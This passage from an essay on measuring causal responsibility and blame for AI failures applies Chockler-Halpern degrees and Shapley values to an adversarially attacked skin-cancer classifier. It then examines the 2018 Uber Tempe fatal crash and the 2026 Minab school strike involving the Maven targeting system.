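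In the faulty-camera case, the intruder and the camera each have a degree of 1/2, because one other thing would have to change before either became decisive. In the original case, all five causes in the table are already decisive, so each has a degree of 1. The measure shows whether other causes would have been enough without a given cause, but it cannot rank causes that were all necessary.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which situations the model allows. In the example with two intruders, the first intruder's degree is 1 if the model allows a situation in which the first stays away and the second's program is installed but fails to run. If the model excludes that situation as unrealistic, the first intruder's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same for Suzy, and they let whoever builds the model decide which situations to allow.

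Calculating the degree is also hard for large models, because the number of possible contingencies grows exponentially with the number of variables. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly applied such definitions to small problems like the rock-throwing one, and that applying them directly to training a deep network would be difficult. For their own stage effects, they apply only the but-for test to each stage.

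### Shares that add up

If several parties split a compensation bill, their shares must add up to the whole. Shapley values have this property. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order of adding the causes one at a time.

Suppose an error requires both a perturbation and a fragile classifier. If we add the perturbation first, no error occurs, so the perturbation gets 0 credit. Adding the fragile classifier then produces the error, so the classifier gets a credit of 1. In the reverse order, the perturbation gets 1 and the classifier gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each cause gets 1/2.

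Now suppose either of two causes is enough to produce the error, as with the perturbation and the camera fault. Whichever comes first gets 1, and the other adds nothing. Each cause again averages 1/2, so the Shapley values are the same in these two cases, although the degrees of responsibility differ. In a third case, which combines the first two, the classifier is fragile and either the intruder or the camera is enough to set off the error.

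| Case | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation and fragile classifier, both needed | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Perturbation and camera fault, either enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Fragile classifier needed, with either the perturbation or the camera fault | 1 for the classifier, 1/2 for each of the others | 2/3 for the classifier, 1/6 for each of the others |

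A weakness of Shapley values is that they depend on how the court divides the causes, and the calculation can't show which division is right. If the court lists two necessary causes, the perturbation and the fragile classifier, the intruder's share is 1/2. If it lists the five in the first table and treats each as separately necessary, the intruder's share falls to 1/5, although the attack is the same. In a dispute over money, a manufacturer would therefore want its own conduct described as one decision and the clinic's as many.

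### What the numbers leave out

All of these measures treat causes alike, whether or not anyone did something wrong. The patient's decision to visit this clinic was also necessary for the missed diagnosis, so it has a degree of responsibility of 1. Nobody would blame the patient, because going to a clinic breaks no rule and is sensible. To exclude the visit and keep the missing second check, the court needs a norm, such as a professional rule that a doctor must review every photograph the classifier clears.

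Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their definition of responsibility. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he was wrong to order the bombings would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed. Similarly, the intruder and the manufacturer can both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although only the intruder meant to do harm.

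The measures also don't reflect how much control each party had. The manufacturer could have changed the training but probably had no access to the clinic's network. The clinic could have secured its network and added a second check but could not retrain the classifier.

Chockler and Halpern do offer a way to include foresight. Their degree of blame is the responsibility a person could have expected before acting:

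blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × responsibility in it)

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each knew they had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot.

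We can calculate the manufacturer's blame for leaving out adversarial training the same way. Suppose that before selling the classifier, it believed there was a 20% chance that an attack at one of its clinics would cause a missed melanoma. In half of these cases, adversarial training would have prevented the miss, so the manufacturer's responsibility is 1. In the other half, a second fault would also have been enough to cause the miss, so its responsibility is 1/2. Its blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.15. If the manufacturer had never heard of adversarial examples and gave such an attack no chance, its blame would be 0.

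Judging blame only by what a person knew would reward ignorance, so Chockler and Halpern also consider what the person should have known. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The blame is 0 based on what the doctor knew. But if the medical literature documents the danger well, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and the court has to choose between them.

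### Does the attack relieve the developer?

The manufacturer's most natural defence is that the classifier worked on ordinary photographs and failed only because an intruder broke into someone else's network and altered a file. In common-law countries, a third party's deliberate act can break the legal link between a defendant's conduct and a harm. Courts are less willing to find such a break if the defendant should have foreseen the act and had a duty to guard against it.

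The two ways of counting give different answers here. If the error needed both the attack and the fragile classifier, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the intruder's guilt does not reduce the manufacturer's responsibility. With Shapley values, every further necessary cause reduces the manufacturer's share. Degree of responsibility is suited to judging whether the manufacturer did anything wrong, since a burglar's guilt does not excuse a security firm that left the door unlocked. Shapley values are suited to dividing the compensation among the defendants. EU product liability law already follows the first approach for the patient's own claim, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

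Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013, so the manufacturer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen this kind of attack. It is like the doctor whose drug had a well-documented side effect. It can still argue that knowing an attack was possible in a laboratory did not give it reason to expect one in a clinic, where an intruder would need network access and a motive for hiding a melanoma. That argument lowers the probability in the formula for blame, but not to zero.

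A better defence is that adversarial training, the obvious precaution, would have done more harm than good. It made the networks that Mouton and colleagues tested considerably less accurate on unaltered tissue images. If the mole classifier lost as much accuracy, the manufacturer could argue that guarding against a rare crime would have caused many more wrong diagnoses among ordinary patients.

This defence covers the choice of training but not other precautions. The manufacturer could have required the camera to digitally sign each photograph, so that the software would reject any file altered afterwards. That would have stopped this intruder without affecting the classifier's accuracy, though it would not stop someone who put a small sticker next to the mole before the clinic took the picture. The attack therefore does not relieve the manufacturer of responsibility if a cheap precaution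 would have prevented it, and an expert can establish which precautions were available without knowing which neurons the perturbation acted through.

### The Tempe crash

A well-documented accident shows how investigators, prosecutors and a company dealt with a failure that had several causes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's software misclassified what its sensors detected, although nobody had attacked the car, and people had removed several safeguards that could have prevented the collision.

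The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
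| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The changing labels were damaging because, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system discarded an object's earlier positions each time its label changed and treated it as new. It therefore had no record that Herzberg had been moving steadily across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

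The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because the software often raised false alarms and the human operator was supposed to take over. After that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The system was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

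People had written the rules for discarding positions and delaying the brakes, so investigators could trace these parts of the failure to design decisions in the usual way. The changing labels are more like the errors of a learned classifier. The board assumed that an experimental system would make such mistakes and asked why nothing else had caught this one. None of its 19 findings concerns the parameters or activations of a trained model.

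The evidence suggests that several changes would each have been enough to prevent the death:

- An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The operator was looking down from six seconds before impact until about one second before.
- Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.
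- In Uber's own simulation, a version of its software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time.

By the but-for test, the operator's inattention, the disabled brakes and the faulty software were therefore all causes of the crash, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that degree of responsibility can also describe how well a system tolerates faults. If three working safeguards could each have stopped the car, each would have a degree of 1/3 for a safe outcome, and the car could still have stopped if any two had failed. Uber lost this tolerance by removing safeguards, and with the other two missing, avoiding a crash depended entirely on the operator.

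The board nevertheless ranked the causes. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, which it attributed to distraction by a personal phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

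Counterfactuals alone do not produce this order. The board relied on the norm that the operator's main task was to watch the road. Its own evidence on foresight and control points more towards the company. People are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and the board said Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely looked at video from the driver-facing camera. The company trained operators to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, but its software did not allow for this. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

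The board does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors had to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county's attorney to avoid a conflict of interest. That attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Polk also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

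Prosecutors then charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The defence argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving one person alone in the car. It also disputed the account of her phone use, saying that she had been looking at a work messaging program while a television show played on another phone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

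Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its test programme in Arizona, as Fortune (2019) reported. The company faced consequences, but no criminal court examined its decisions. There may be good legal reasons for treating a distracted driver and a careless company differently. Polk's letter gave none, so the public cannot judge whether the difference was justified in this case.

### The strike on the school in Minab

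The Tempe investigators had logs accurate to a fraction of a second and published their findings. The public has no comparable logs or findings for a much deadlier failure in 2026. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. Reports put the death toll at 150 or more, including at least 123 children.

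US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform with AI features from the company Palantir. It helped them to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported for Newsweek. Accounts of its part in the Minab strike differ:

- The news agency Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.
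- Former officials told Newsweek that AI systems in the war had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.
- The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.
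- Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Next Web reported this in June 2026 in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

Most of these statements could be true together. A system can work as programmed and still recommend a school as a target if its data describe the building as a military site, and a person can approve the recommendation without checking it. Some coverage goes further than the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is based on Bloomberg's investigation, which listed reliance on AI as only one of several factors.

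Knowing that a human made the final decision does not settle much either. The operator in Tempe was also supposed to make the final decision. The responsibility of the person who approved the strike depends on what they saw, how long they had to check it, and whether they had any reason to doubt it.

It is unclear whether the AI made a difference. If every available source described the school as a military site, human analysts working without Maven might have chosen the same target. The outdated intelligence would then be a but-for cause, and Maven's recommendation might not be. If newer images were available and an analyst with more time would have looked at them, the speed of the process was also a cause. To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need the data Maven used, its recommendation, any warnings people received, and a record of who reviewed the target and for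 how long.

The Pentagon may have much of this information. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not published them by 26 November.
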